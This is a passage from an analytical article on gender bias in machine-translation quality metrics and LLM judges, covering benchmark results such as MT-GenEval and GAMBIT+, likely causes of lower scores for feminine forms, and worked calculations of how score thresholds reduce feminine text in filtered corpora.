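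Zaranis and colleagues tested whether adding the earlier sentence as context helps. The trained metrics have no separate input for context, so the researchers put it in front of both the source and the translation. In the first variant, the context was in English on both sides, so the "translation" began in English. In the second, the translation side had a machine translation of the context instead. The table shows the error rates on masculine and feminine sources, averaged over the eight languages.

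| Metric | English context: masculine | Feminine | Φ | Translated context: masculine | Feminine | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 6.68 |
| CometKiwi 23 XL | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 5.09 |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 0.09 | 0.19 | 2.20 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 4.85 |
| xCOMET XL | 0.11 | 0.45 | 4.53 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 7.03 |
| xCOMET XXL | 0.07 | 0.32 | 4.97 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 5.47 |
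| MetricX 23 L | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 1.53 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 0.17 | 0.26 | 1.54 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 1.60 |

For CometKiwi 22, translating the context reduced the total error rate from 28% to 19%, but only because errors on sentences about men fell. Errors on sentences about women rose slightly, and Φ increased from 0.84 to 6.68. A developer who compared only total error rates would have chosen the variant with the larger gender gap.

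The value of 6.68 should be read with care because it is much higher than 0.28 divided by 0.10, which is 2.8. Zaranis and colleagues compute Φ for each language and then average the eight results, so languages with very few masculine errors dominate the average. For CometKiwi 22 with translated context, Φ was 10.8 in Russian, 1.5 in Hindi and 0.8 in Arabic. For CometKiwi 23 XXL, Φ more than doubled even though the average error rates hardly changed.

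The researchers conclude that translated context increases gender disparities for all the trained metrics. This is true when disparity is measured by Φ, but the difference between the two average error rates grew only for the three CometKiwi models. It shrank for both xCOMET models and MetricX 23 XL. For MetricX 23 L it shrank slightly and changed direction, from 13 points more errors on masculine sources to 11 points more on feminine ones. For xCOMET XL, errors fell for both genders. Translating the context did not always improve accuracy, since the total error rate of MetricX 23 XL rose from 22% to 28%.

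The gap may be larger because the machine-translated context itself favours masculine forms, though switching from Meta's NLLB system to Google Translate did not change the trend. None of the seven metrics was trained to use context, so these results may not apply to a metric designed for whole documents. The results are relevant to EuroLLM-22B, though, because its developers apply CometKiwi 22 to document-length translations.

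### Why ties make some LLM judges look fair

On ambiguous sources, Mistral 7B had an average ratio of 0.9961, one of the best results in the study. But a metric also gives the two forms equal scores if it cannot distinguish them. When the preceding sentence revealed the gender, Mistral 7B gave both translations the same score in 85% of cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 55%, Gemma 2 9B in 50% and GPT-4o in 38%. These LLMs mostly gave scores of 85, 90, 95 or 100, and a difference of one or two letters rarely justifies a five-point gap.

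Ties also push Φ towards 1. A judge that scored both genders equally in 85% of cases and always scored the masculine form higher in the rest would have error rates of 100% on feminine sources and 85% on masculine ones, so its Φ would be only 1.18. Mistral 7B's actual error rates were 96% and 79%, with a Φ of 1.22. A Φ this close to 1 is compatible with a strong preference for masculine forms whenever the scores differ.

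The judges with fewer ties had clearer gaps. GPT-4o failed to score the right form higher for 61% of feminine sources and 24% of masculine ones. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 81% and 31%. Zaranis and colleagues therefore advise against this kind of prompt where gender matters, and recommend MetricX 23 XL or CometKiwi 23 XXL, which have fairly small gaps and low error rates.

All four of these LLMs date from 2024 or earlier. Jang and colleagues tested more recent ones, GPT-4.1-mini and o3, but with a different prompt, which deducts points for each error. When the source reveals the gender, GPT-4.1-mini was right in 94% of German cases, 88.5% of Arabic and 72% of Hindi, so it detects grammatical gender most of the time. Neither study tested Gemma-4-31B-it, which grades NVIDIA's translations into Indian languages.

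### Gender-neutral wording

mGeNTE comes from the proceedings of the European Parliament. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, describe 1,500 entries for each of four language pairs, and in half of them the English source is gender-ambiguous. Each entry contains the Parliament's own translation, which is gendered, and a neutral one by a professional translator. Italian *i pensionati* ("the pensioners", masculine) becomes *le persone pensionate* ("retired people"), for example. For the ambiguous sources, the gendered version mostly uses masculine forms generically, for mixed or unknown groups. The test therefore compares neutral wording mainly with masculine wording.

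Zaranis and colleagues divided the neutral score by the gendered score for Italian, Spanish and German. All metrics except MetricX 23 and Mistral 7B scored the neutral versions significantly lower. The newer MetricX models no longer stand out, according to the ratios that Jang and colleagues report:

| Language | CometKiwi 22 | CometKiwi 23 XL | MetricX 24 L | MetricX 24 XL | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
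| German | 0.9737 | 0.9643 | 0.9918 | 0.9877 | 0.9820 |
| Spanish | 0.9689 | 0.9513 | 0.9805 | 0.9756 | 0.9801 |
| Italian | 0.9694 | 0.9436 | 0.9737 | 0.9707 | 0.9797 |

CometKiwi 22 scores the neutral versions about 3% lower. This gap is larger than the one between feminine and masculine forms in the same three languages, although the two comparisons use different sentences.

The gender-neutral pairs are weaker evidence of bias than the feminine and masculine pairs, because their sentences differ in more than gender. There is also no standard way to neutralise a sentence. When Savoldi and colleagues had three translators neutralise the same 200 sentences, the translators produced identical solutions in only 9 to 15% of cases, depending on the language. Some solutions also change the meaning. One English source says that pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law, and the neutral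 Spanish version begins *Hay pensionistas que están a favor*, "There are pensioners who are in favour". This is a weaker claim, so a careful human rater might deduct points for it too.

The right ratio is also debatable. Zaranis and colleagues argue that neutral translations should ideally score higher than gendered ones, because they include everyone without losing accuracy, and treat equal scores as the minimum. A reader who considers the generic masculine equally correct would expect a ratio of 1. Nearly all the measured ratios fall short of both standards.

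*FairTranslate* (2025) found a similar ranking in French with other measures. When LLMs translated English sentences, masculine forms scored highest and inclusive forms lowest, both on BLEU and on a version of COMET that uses a human reference. But these scores measure the LLMs' own translations, so a fair metric would give the same result if the LLMs are worse at producing inclusive French.

### Differences between occupations

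The largest test so far is *GAMBIT+*, which Filandrianos, Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025) built for the 2025 WMT competition. It starts from short English texts, such as news reports and conversations, that each mention a person by occupation without revealing the person's gender. Together, the texts cover every occupation in the International Labour Organization's standard classification. The LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated them into eleven languages with grammatical gender, then produced a second version of each translation with the gender of the occupation changed. It also translated the English texts into Turkish and Finnish, which have no grammatical gender, to serve as additional sources. Pairing the three source languages with the eleven target languages gives 33 language pairs, with 8,771 texts each. The organisers and the competing teams ran ten usable metrics on them.

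The headline table gives the average absolute difference between the two scores,

Δ<sub>abs</sub> = |*M*(*s*, *t*<sub>male</sub>) − *M*(*s*, *t*<sub>female</sub>)|,

where *M* is the metric and the two *t* are the translations. To compare metrics with different scales, Filandrianos and colleagues divide this by *R*, the difference between the highest and the lowest value they observed for the metric:

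Δ<sub>norm</sub> = 100% × Δ<sub>abs</sub> / *R*.

The normalised differences range from 3.1% for the metric Polyic-3 to 104% for UvA-MT, with rankedCOMET at 71%. The difference is 4.1% for CometKiwi 22, or 0.01 on its own scale, and 11.9% for MetricX-25-QE, the 2025 version of MetricX for quality estimation.

These figures are average absolute differences, so they do not show which gender scores higher. If one feminine translation scores 0.01 higher than its masculine counterpart and another scores 0.01 lower, the average absolute difference is 0.01, although neither gender has an advantage. A metric that reacts erratically to small changes can therefore produce the same average as one that consistently favours men.

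A second problem is that the average difference for UvA-MT is 104% of *R* (0.1314 against 0.126). Two scores cannot be further apart than the highest and lowest scores, so *R* cannot be the range of single scores, though it may be a range of averages. This means the percentages are not shares of the metric's scale. They are a poor basis for ranking metrics by bias, because a metric with a narrow *R* gets a high percentage even if its raw differences are small.

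The same problem may explain why the normalised differences are larger with English sources than with Finnish or Turkish ones. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that this is because English marks gender more, but UvA-MT, the metric with the largest value, was run only on English sources. Without UvA-MT, the headline value for English falls from 22% to 13% (the average of the other nine metrics), which is roughly the average for Finnish and Turkish sources. The larger differences with English may therefore be mostly due to including this one metric.

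Another weakness is that the translations are synthetic. A second Claude model checked a tenth of them and judged that the paired translations differed only in gender in more than 90% of cases for every language except Icelandic, where the figure was 86.75%. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, believe that the Icelandic data are worse than this figure suggests. Icelandic generally uses masculine job titles for women as well, and of 394 titles in an earlier study, 381 were masculine. To create a contrast, Claude often invented feminine forms, such as *rithöfundarkonunnar* for a woman writer. For "professor" it kept the same noun and added *Herra* and *Frú* ("Mr" and "Mrs"), which are rarely used in Icelandic. A metric should give an invented word a lower score, so these errors probably explain part of the difference for Icelandic, which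 is the largest among the eleven languages with English sources. Ingimundarson and colleagues give examples but did not count how many pairs are affected.

Filandrianos and colleagues also found that texts with more gendered words show larger differences. The correlation is 0.47 for UvA-MT but weak, at 0.22 or less, for the other nine metrics.

The results by occupation, the most informative part of the study, do show which form scores higher. A plus sign means the masculine form scores higher on average. The table shows eight of the twenty occupations with the most extreme averages.

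| Occupation | Average of all metrics | CometKiwi 22 | MetricX-25-QE | baseCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships' engineers | +18.0% | +11.9% | +27.0% | +5.9% |
| Plumbers and pipe fitters | +16.4% | +9.3% | +33.9% | +5.3% |
| Hunters and trappers | +15.6% | +8.5% | +36.0% | +4.8% |
| Secretaries | −0.8% | +1.1% | −13.1% | +3.3% |
| Nursing professionals | −3.3% | −2.3% | −15.2% | −0.3% |
| Midwifery professionals | −4.7% | −5.8% | −28.1% | +3.3% |
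| Child care workers | −6.9% | −3.9% | −21.7% | −0.7% |
| Fashion and other models | −7.2% | −6.1% | −25.2% | +0.8% |

The feminine form scores higher for some jobs that people associate with women, but there are few of these and the differences are smaller. The tenth-largest difference favouring the feminine form is only −0.8%, for secretaries, compared with +15.4% for electronics engineering technicians, the tenth-largest favouring the masculine form.

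Results vary widely between metrics, which the averages don't show. Most of the advantage for feminine forms comes from UvA-MT and the two MetricX-25 models. On baseCOMET, the masculine form scores higher even for midwives. The percentages have the same scaling problem as before, but their signs do not depend on the scale, and they suggest that the choice of metric determines whose translations score lower. A filter based on baseCOMET would tend to score feminine forms lower in most of the listed jobs, while one based on MetricX-25-QE would score female plumbers below male plumbers and male nurses below female nurses.

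## Why do feminine forms score lower, and can the lower score be deserved?

The direct way to test why feminine forms score lower would be to retrain a metric with one suspected cause removed. None of the studies that measured the gap did this, so the proposed explanations are hypotheses, and most of the evidence for them is indirect.

### A gap without a source sentence

Filandrianos and colleagues included two baseline metrics that use only half the usual input. The first, sentinel-src, scores only the source sentence, so it always gives the masculine and feminine translations the same score. The second, sentinel-cand, scores only the translation. Its scores for the two forms differed by 0.056 on average, or 9.7% of the range *R*, so a metric can evidently separate the two forms without checking them against a source.

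Sentinel-cand scores the masculine form higher for ships' engineers (by 9.7%), plumbers (9.4%) and hunters (6.4%), and the feminine form higher for child care workers (3.5%), fashion models (2.5%) and nurses (1.4%). Metrics that, unlike sentinel-cand, use the source sentence show much the same pattern. The reasons may differ, but at least part of their gap could come from how usual the wording looks, regardless of what the source sentence means.

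### Common and rare forms

The most obvious candidate is frequency, because the encoder inside a QE metric has learned from large amounts of text which words tend to occur together, and masculine forms are more common in most text. *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (2023) counted job titles in the German part of OPUS-100, a public collection of translations, and found 1,351 feminine forms and only 7 neutral forms with the ending *\*in*. Its ratio of neutral to feminine to masculine forms, 1:193:1845, implies about 13,000 masculine forms, so fewer than one title in ten was feminine. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), a report on Meta's speech and text translation system, used short lists of gendered nouns and pronouns and found that masculine words predominate in most of the English datasets it examined. In some sources, most of the speakers are also men. Men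 spoke 67% of the sentences in the English–French proceedings of the European Parliament, according to *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), and French speakers often mark their own gender when they talk about themselves.

There is good evidence that frequency matters in translation systems. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that a system gives an ambiguous word the translation that is most probable according to its training data, so a surplus of masculine forms makes the masculine the default. Currey and colleagues came close to testing this experimentally by adding gender-balanced examples to the training data of three systems. They counted a sentence as correct only if the system translated both its masculine and feminine versions with the right gender. Accuracy rose from 63% to 72% in French and from 80% to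 87% in Russian, but did not improve in German.

However, systems do not always choose the more common form. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined systems that translate recorded speech, and compared the gender they chose for a word with the gender more common for that word in their training data. In Spanish, the masculine form was more common in 400 of 453 examples, but one group of systems chose the feminine in 116 of those 400. In the 53 examples where the feminine was more common, the systems chose the masculine 31 times. Some of these choices were presumably right because the speaker was a man. The systems therefore use other evidence besides frequency.

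How a model splits words may add to the effect. Language models break rare words into several pieces, and feminine forms are rarer than masculine ones. *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* concludes that this splitting can reinforce gender bias, but the researchers expect some bias would remain even if both forms had the same number of pieces.

All these figures come from translation systems and their data, whereas the encoder of a QE metric was trained on other text. None of these studies checked whether a metric's gap is largest for words whose feminine form is rarest, though this would be fairly easy to test. Frequency also explains the lower scores of neutral wording less directly. A form like *Mechaniker\*in* is almost absent from the German data, but many neutral translations in mGeNTE use ordinary words, such as *persone pensionate*.

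### Human raters and the translations they graded

A QE metric learns from human grades, so if the graders marked feminine forms down, the metric would learn to do the same. The evidence that graders do this is thin. Currey and colleagues asked two professional translators per language to judge whether translations had the right gender, and mixed in correct human translations without telling them. The two judges agreed well on these in Spanish and German, with scores of 0.89 and 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The scores for French, Hindi and Russian were 0.25 or lower. Currey and colleagues suspect that some judges were biased and penalised correct translations, but they don't report whether feminine translations were penalised more. Agreement scores can also be low when nearly every item is correct, because a few stray judgments then lower the score a lot.

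Metrics could learn to score feminine forms lower even if the raters were fair. Most of the grades used to train metrics are for machine translations. If the translation systems handled sentences about women worse, feminine forms would appear more often in translations with low grades, and a metric could learn to associate those forms with low quality. This is plausible because Currey and colleagues also found that commercial systems translated such sentences worse in 2022. But none of these studies counted the feminine forms in the graded translations.

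### Stereotypes and the number of gendered words

Some metrics score female midwives above male ones, which a general surplus of masculine forms cannot explain. These metrics must also connect gender with particular jobs. Translation systems similarly default to masculine forms, with stereotyped exceptions. *Building Bridges* (2024) found that when systems translated single English nouns into German, 93 to 96% of the translations were masculine and only 2 to 4% were feminine. The feminine ones were mostly for jobs such as kindergarten teacher and secretary. Frequency may also explain these stereotypes at the level of single words, since texts probably mention female midwives more often than male ones.

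Filandrianos and colleagues propose that penalties also add up with each gendered word. They measure this with gender density:

gender density = number of words that differ between the two translations / average length of the two translations.

Their reasoning draws on how people grade translations. In one common method, the rater gives a single overall grade, and a repeated mistake counts once. In another, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the rater marks every error, so a wrong gender on a noun, an article and an adjective counts three times. A metric modeled on MQM would show a larger gap in sentences with more gendered words.

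The correlations give this little support, since they are weak for every metric except UvA-MT. With English sources, CometKiwi 22's correlation is 0.17, so gender density accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the gap, and sentinel-cand's correlation is 0.02. Even these correlations may have little to do with gender, because changing more words in a sentence tends to move any metric's score further. To rule this out, researchers would have to make the same number of harmless changes to words that do not mark gender.

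### Why MetricX 23 came closest to equal scores

A metric's training may also affect the gap. Zaranis and colleagues suggest that the MetricX 23 models had such a small gap because their training data included synthetic examples in which human reference translations receive a perfect score. Both translations in an MT-GenEval pair are human references, so a metric trained this way might give both a high score and be barely affected by a changed ending. The near-equal scores would then be a by-product of learning to recognise human translations, and might not hold for other text.

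Later results are mixed. In Jang and colleagues' tests, MetricX 24 XL came close to equal scores on MT-GenEval but not on GATE, which also uses professional translations. If the newer version kept the synthetic examples, they did not remove the gap there. On the machine translations in GAMBIT+, MetricX-25-QE shows large differences for individual occupations, in both directions. This fits the hypothesis but does not test it, because both the metric version and the sentences changed.

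### The masculine as customary usage

The gap could accurately reflect how people write, though these explanations imply it is a fault. In many languages, the masculine is the customary form for a person of unknown gender, so a score meant to reward natural wording should arguably be higher for the masculine.

In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) divide translation quality into adequacy and fluency. Adequacy is how well a translation preserves the meaning of the source, and fluency is how natural it is in the target language. They argue that when the target language forces the translator to choose a gender, several versions can be equally compatible with the source. The masculine and feminine versions are then equally adequate, but one may still be more fluent.

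For some words, the feminine form is clearly less natural. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, give the Russian example *vrachikha*, a feminine word for a doctor that many Russians consider rude. Speakers therefore use the masculine *vrach* even for a woman, sometimes with a feminine verb. A metric is right to give lower scores to *vrachikha* and to the invented Icelandic job titles in GAMBIT+.

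When the source says that the person is a woman, a masculine translation is wrong, except for words like *vrach*. Yet most metrics make more errors about women than about men, and custom cannot explain those errors. But the score gap between correct feminine and correct masculine pairs almost disappears when the source states the person's gender, as one would expect if custom were the main cause, so custom probably explains a good part of the gap.

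The custom of using masculine forms by default is a weaker defence of using these scores to discard data, because it applies when the writer does not know the person's gender, and translators usually see the whole text. A rare form is not necessarily a mistake, and a filter that reads one sentence at a time may deduct points for a correct choice, as in the librarian example.

The custom of using the masculine for everyone also fits poorly with the results for individual jobs. It would apply to nurses as much as to plumbers, but MetricX-25-QE scores the feminine form higher for nurses. Its scores seem to follow the usual gender of people in the job more than any rule of grammar.

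The objection also assumes that readers understand a generic masculine as neutral. If they picture a man instead, the masculine translation adds information that the English sentence left out. It would then have an adequacy problem by Gain and colleagues' definition, much as the feminine translation does. The tests of QE metrics don't settle this question because they compare scores and don't measure what readers understood.

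### When translations about women really are worse

In the tests with human translations, the two versions are of nearly equal quality by design. The output of translation systems is different. Currey and colleagues ran three anonymous commercial systems on the counterfactual sentences of MT-GenEval and calculated

Δ<sub>qual</sub> = BLEU<sub>male</sub> − BLEU<sub>female</sub>.

A positive value means that the system's translations of sentences about men are closer to the human references.

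| From English to | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Hindi | 6.0 | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| Italian | 9.2 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| French | 9.2 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Spanish | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| German | 13.0 | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| Portuguese | 12.3 | 12.9 | 13.2 |
| Russian | 13.8 | 12.9 | 15.3 |

The gap averages 9.6 points, or 11.0 without Arabic, an exception that Currey and colleagues do not explain. These are large differences for BLEU. Part of the gap must come from gender errors, because a masculine ending on a word about a woman does not match the reference translation.

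But the rest of the feminine translation can also be worse. A native speaker of German read the sentences with the most extreme gaps and found that most differed in quality in parts unrelated to gender. One of the researchers' own systems translated "I wanted my father back" roughly as "I wanted my father", but turned "I wanted my mother back" into "I took care of my mother". This check covered only German sentences selected for their extreme gaps, so it does not show how common such errors are.

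The finding matters for filtering because web crawls contain a lot of machine translation. If translations about women contain more errors, even a fair metric would score them lower on average, and a filter would be right to discard more of them.

It is unclear whether today's systems still have this quality gap, because later tests measure only whether the system gets the person's gender right. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, had several models translate 3,888 English sentences into Italian. Each sentence mentions a person by profession and reveals their gender with a pronoun. TowerInstruct, a translation model based on Meta's Llama 2, got the gender right for 72.9% of the men and 52.0% of the women. Llama 2 itself got 80.8% and 23.3%, so the additional training considerably narrowed the gap between men and women, though accuracy for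 men fell. When the researchers replaced the pronouns with "they", TowerInstruct still chose the masculine in 75% of cases where their software could identify a gender.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models are far more capable. But Manna and colleagues give two examples from September 2025 in which ChatGPT translated a male housekeeper as *la governante* and a female farmer as *il contadino*. Two examples cannot show how often this happens. Speech translation has a similar gap. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, the better of the two kinds of system chose the right form in 77 to 81% of feminine cases and 91 to 94% of masculine ones. None of these results shows whether models still translate the rest of a sentence worse when it is about a woman.

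### Two ways for a filter to be fair

If the groups differ in quality, "fair" can mean two different things. Under equal retention, the filter keeps the same share of each group:

*r*<sub>F</sub> = *r*<sub>M</sub>,

where *r*<sub>F</sub> and *r*<sub>M</sub> are the retention rates of the feminine-inflected and masculine-inflected pairs. Under equal retention among equally good items, only pairs of the same quality need to have the same chance:

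P(kept | good, F) = P(kept | good, M).

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 masculine pairs, of which 80% are good, and 1,000 feminine pairs, of which 70% are good. We can compare a perfect filter with one that misses some good pairs, and more feminine ones than masculine ones. For simplicity, we assume the second filter also rejects every bad pair.

| Filter | Masculine pairs kept | Feminine pairs kept | Share of good pairs kept (masculine, feminine) |
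|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 800 | 700 | 100%, 100% |
| Biased | 720 | 560 | 90%, 80% |

The perfect filter violates equal retention, since it keeps 80% of one group and 70% of the other, but it treats equally good pairs alike. The biased filter fails both tests. It keeps 160 fewer feminine than masculine pairs. If it had kept 90% of the good pairs in both groups, it would have kept 630 feminine pairs, so the difference in quality accounts for 90 of the 160 pairs and the bias for the other 70.

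With these numbers, no filter can keep equal numbers from both groups and also keep exactly the good pairs. To equalize the groups, the developers would have to discard 100 good masculine pairs or keep 100 bad feminine ones. Keeping exactly the good pairs is the better test of a metric because it does not count a translation system's errors against the metric. But even a filter that does this perfectly lowers the feminine share of the corpus from 50% to 46.7%, which is a problem for someone who cares about the corpus's composition.

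The second criterion also depends on who decides which pairs are good. If the human judges share the metric's preference for masculine forms, a biased filter will pass the test. Minimal pairs of human translations largely avoid this problem. When both versions are equally good, the two criteria give the same result, and any difference in retention counts against the metric. A crawled corpus rarely contains such pairs, so if a filter removes a larger share of its feminine sentences than of its masculine ones, someone has to grade a sample by hand to find out how much of the loss is deserved.

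## How much feminine text does a score threshold remove?

A gap of a few percent between masculine and feminine scores can become a much larger gap in the share of text that a filter keeps. Zaranis and colleagues used CometKiwi 23 XXL to score the masculine and feminine Italian translations of each gender-ambiguous English sentence in MT-GenEval. A threshold of 0.8, which they mark as typical for filtering, would keep 75% of the masculine translations but only 63% of the feminine ones.

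The filter discards 25% of the masculine translations and 37% of the feminine ones. The paired translations differ only in gender, and with about 1,100 sentences, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

### From a few percent to twelve points

A small gap in average scores becomes a larger gap in the share of translations that pass, because most scores lie close together. Suppose, using invented numbers that resemble the Italian example, that masculine translations average 0.87 and feminine ones average 4% less, or 0.835, both with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.10. The threshold of 0.8 is then 0.7 standard deviations below the masculine average but only 0.35 below the feminine one. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), 76% of the masculine translations pass and 64% of the feminine ones. The difference is this large because 0.035 is about a third of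 the standard deviation, and many translations score within 0.035 of the threshold.

The same reasoning works backwards from the real figures. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the retention rate at threshold *t* is

*r* = *N*((μ − *t*) / σ),

where *N*(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above its mean. A retention rate of 75% corresponds to *z* = 0.674 and one of 63% to *z* = 0.332. If both groups have the same spread, the feminine scores are therefore shifted down by 0.674 − 0.332 = 0.342, or about a third of a standard deviation.

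The effect of the same 4% gap depends on how spread out the scores are. Suppose the threshold still keeps 75% of the masculine translations. It would keep 69% of the feminine ones if the standard deviation were 0.20, but only 49% if it were 0.05. An average score ratio is therefore not enough to predict what a filter removes.

### The feminine share after filtering

For feminine-inflected pairs, the earlier formula for a group's share after filtering becomes

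*p*′ = *p r*<sub>F</sub> / (*p r*<sub>F</sub> + (1 − *p*) *r*<sub>M</sub>).

In a set of 1,000 gendered pairs, 300 of them feminine, the Italian rates would leave 189 feminine and 525 masculine pairs, so the feminine share would fall from 30% to 26.5%. The filter would remove 111 feminine pairs. It would remove 75 of them even at the masculine rate, and the other 36 because feminine pairs survive at a lower rate.

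A second filter with the same effect would lower the share to 23.2%, because each such filter multiplies the number of feminine pairs per masculine pair by 0.63/0.75, or 0.84. Running the same filter twice would remove nothing more, since every pair that passed the first time would pass again. The losses add up only if the second filter uses a different score or a higher threshold and again removes a larger proportion of feminine pairs than of masculine pairs. Developers combine filters, often a noise detector and a QE metric, but the gender tests described so far did not include a noise detector such as Bicleaner.

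How much feminine text is removed also depends on where the threshold is set. The table assumes normal distributions, a shift of 0.342 standard deviations for feminine text, and a corpus that is 30% feminine before filtering.

| Masculine pairs kept | Feminine pairs kept | Difference in points | Feminine share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.6% | 1.4 | 29.7% |
| 90% | 82.6% | 7.4 | 28.2% |
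| 75% | 63.0% | 12.0 | 26.5% |
| 50% | 36.6% | 13.4 | 23.9% |
| 25% | 15.5% | 9.5 | 20.9% |
| 10% | 5.2% | 4.8 | 18.3% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.6 | 14.0% |

A lenient filter hardly changes the balance, because few scores lie near its threshold. The percentage-point difference between the two retention rates is largest when the threshold falls in the middle of the scores, where they are most concentrated. But the feminine share depends on the ratio of the two rates, which drops from 0.99 in the first row to 0.38 in the last, so the share keeps falling as the filter gets stricter. A developer who keeps the best-scoring half of a corpus, as Peter and colleagues did, would get about 24% feminine pairs if the metric had this gap.

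The bottom rows are the least reliable. CometKiwi scores cannot exceed 1, so the real distribution is lopsided, and the few highest-scoring translations may not follow a bell curve.

### Why picking the best candidate is harsher

Reranking can shift the balance further than a threshold does, partly because it keeps so few candidates. The TranslateGemma developers keep one translation out of 128, which is like setting a threshold that fewer than 1% of candidates pass. Suppose half of the 128 candidates are feminine, and the metric has the same gap as in the Italian example. The top 1% then contains about 38 feminine candidates for every 100 masculine ones, so the translation kept is feminine about 28% of the time.

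The candidates also translate the same sentence, so their scores usually vary much less than scores across a whole corpus, which makes the same gap larger relative to the spread. In the extreme case, two candidates differ only in their gendered words, and even a tiny gap decides which one is kept.

If a filter keeps only the higher-scoring of a sentence's masculine and feminine versions, the share of feminine text that remains depends on how often the feminine version scores higher. For CometKiwi 22 in Spanish, the feminine version scores 1.7% lower on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3%. If these differences are normally distributed, the feminine version scores higher in about 30% of sentences, so the filter would turn an even split into about 30% feminine and 70% masculine.

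If nearly all of a translation system's candidates are masculine, filtering by the metric can remove little feminine text, but only because the system produced little to begin with. Zaranis and colleagues also tried reranking on a real system, and the gender balance moved in different directions depending on the metric.

### Why a real corpus may lose less

The 75% and 63% figures come from one language pair and one metric, which has the widest gap in its family. EuroLLM filters with CometKiwi 22. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of only 2.1% for that metric in Italian, so EuroLLM's filter probably removes fewer feminine pairs than the example suggests.

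The example also uses only sources that leave the gender ambiguous. When the source reveals the gender, the gap almost disappears. For CometKiwi 23 XXL in Italian, it is 0.9% for human translations and zero on average for Google Translate's. Suppose half of a corpus's feminine pairs have an ambiguous source and survive at 63%, while the other half survive at the masculine rate of 75%. Then 69% of the feminine pairs survive overall, and their share of the corpus falls from 30% to 28.3% rather than to 26.5%.

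Unlike MT-GenEval, real corpora contain misaligned and garbled pairs. If a developer sets the threshold just high enough to remove these, most good translations may score far above it, as in the top rows of the table. But if the good translations score close to the threshold, the loss could be as large as in the example or larger.

A filter can also change the gender balance for reasons unrelated to word endings. In the Japanese–English corpus that de Mello and Takada examined, CometKiwi scored self-contained statements of fact higher than sentences that need context. If women appear more often in one of these kinds of text than in the other, filtering will raise or lower their share even if the metric treats both genders alike.

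### How much feminine text there is to start with

The worked example starts with 30% feminine text, which is realistic for some data. *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0* (2021) contains 5,210 sentences that address only a woman and 12,164 that address only a man, so 30% of these are feminine. Among sentences that mark only the speaker's gender, 37% are feminine.

Spanish corpora contain less feminine text. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) analyzed two random samples of 1,000 sentence pairs from each of four English–Spanish corpora. The study used GPT-4 Turbo to identify every Spanish noun and pronoun, classify whether it refers to a person, and label its grammatical gender. In the English sentences, it counted occurrences of 18 words such as "he", "she", "man" and "woman". The table combines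 the two samples from each corpus.

| Corpus | Feminine share of gendered words in English | Feminine share of person words in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament proceedings | 41% | 20% |
| CCAligned (web pages) | 48% | 19% |
| Global Voices (news and stories) | 41% | 18% |
| WMT-News | 23% | 15% |

Part of the difference between the languages is due to the method, which leaves all occupations out of the English list. But Spanish also uses the masculine plural for mixed groups, and Derner and colleagues count *doctores* as masculine even if some of the doctors are women. The Spanish column therefore counts grammatical forms rather than people, which is the relevant count for a metric affected by those forms.

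On 100 sentences that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4 Turbo found and correctly classified 89% of the words. The feminine share may be too high, because it includes words like *la persona* ("the person"), which is grammatically feminine whoever it refers to. Words with one fixed gender make up 5.8% of the references to people, and about three quarters of them count as feminine. Without them, the feminine share would fall from about 18% to 14%.

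A filter with the retention rates of the Italian example would reduce the feminine share of a Spanish corpus from 18% to 15.6%. This loss is smaller in percentage points than in the 30% example, but larger relative to the starting share.

The European Parliament data also show that counting women's sentences and counting feminine words can give different results. *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* reports that women spoke about a third of the sentences in its data, but only 20% of the Spanish words for people in Derner and colleagues' samples are feminine. The two studies use different selections of the proceedings.

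In *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training*, Choubey, Currey and colleagues (2021) counted feminine and masculine sentences in the training data for five translation systems. They called an English sentence feminine if it contained a feminine pronoun and no masculine pronouns or other masculine words, and used the reverse rule for masculine sentences.

| English paired with | Feminine sentences | Masculine sentences | All others |
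|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.7% | 4.8% | 94.5% |
| French | 0.9% | 3.1% | 96.0% |
| Hebrew | 1.9% | 4.9% | 93.2% |
| Italian | 1.9% | 4.9% | 93.2% |
| Russian | 0.5% | 2.4% | 97.1% |

In the German data, masculine sentences outnumber feminine ones by almost seven to one. These sentences contain a pronoun that reveals gender, so a QE filter probably treats most of them nearly alike. The filter is most likely to remove the feminine forms in the last column, where a translator into Spanish or Italian has used a feminine noun for an English word like "librarian". Choubey and colleagues counted only the English side, so the number of such forms in their data is unknown.

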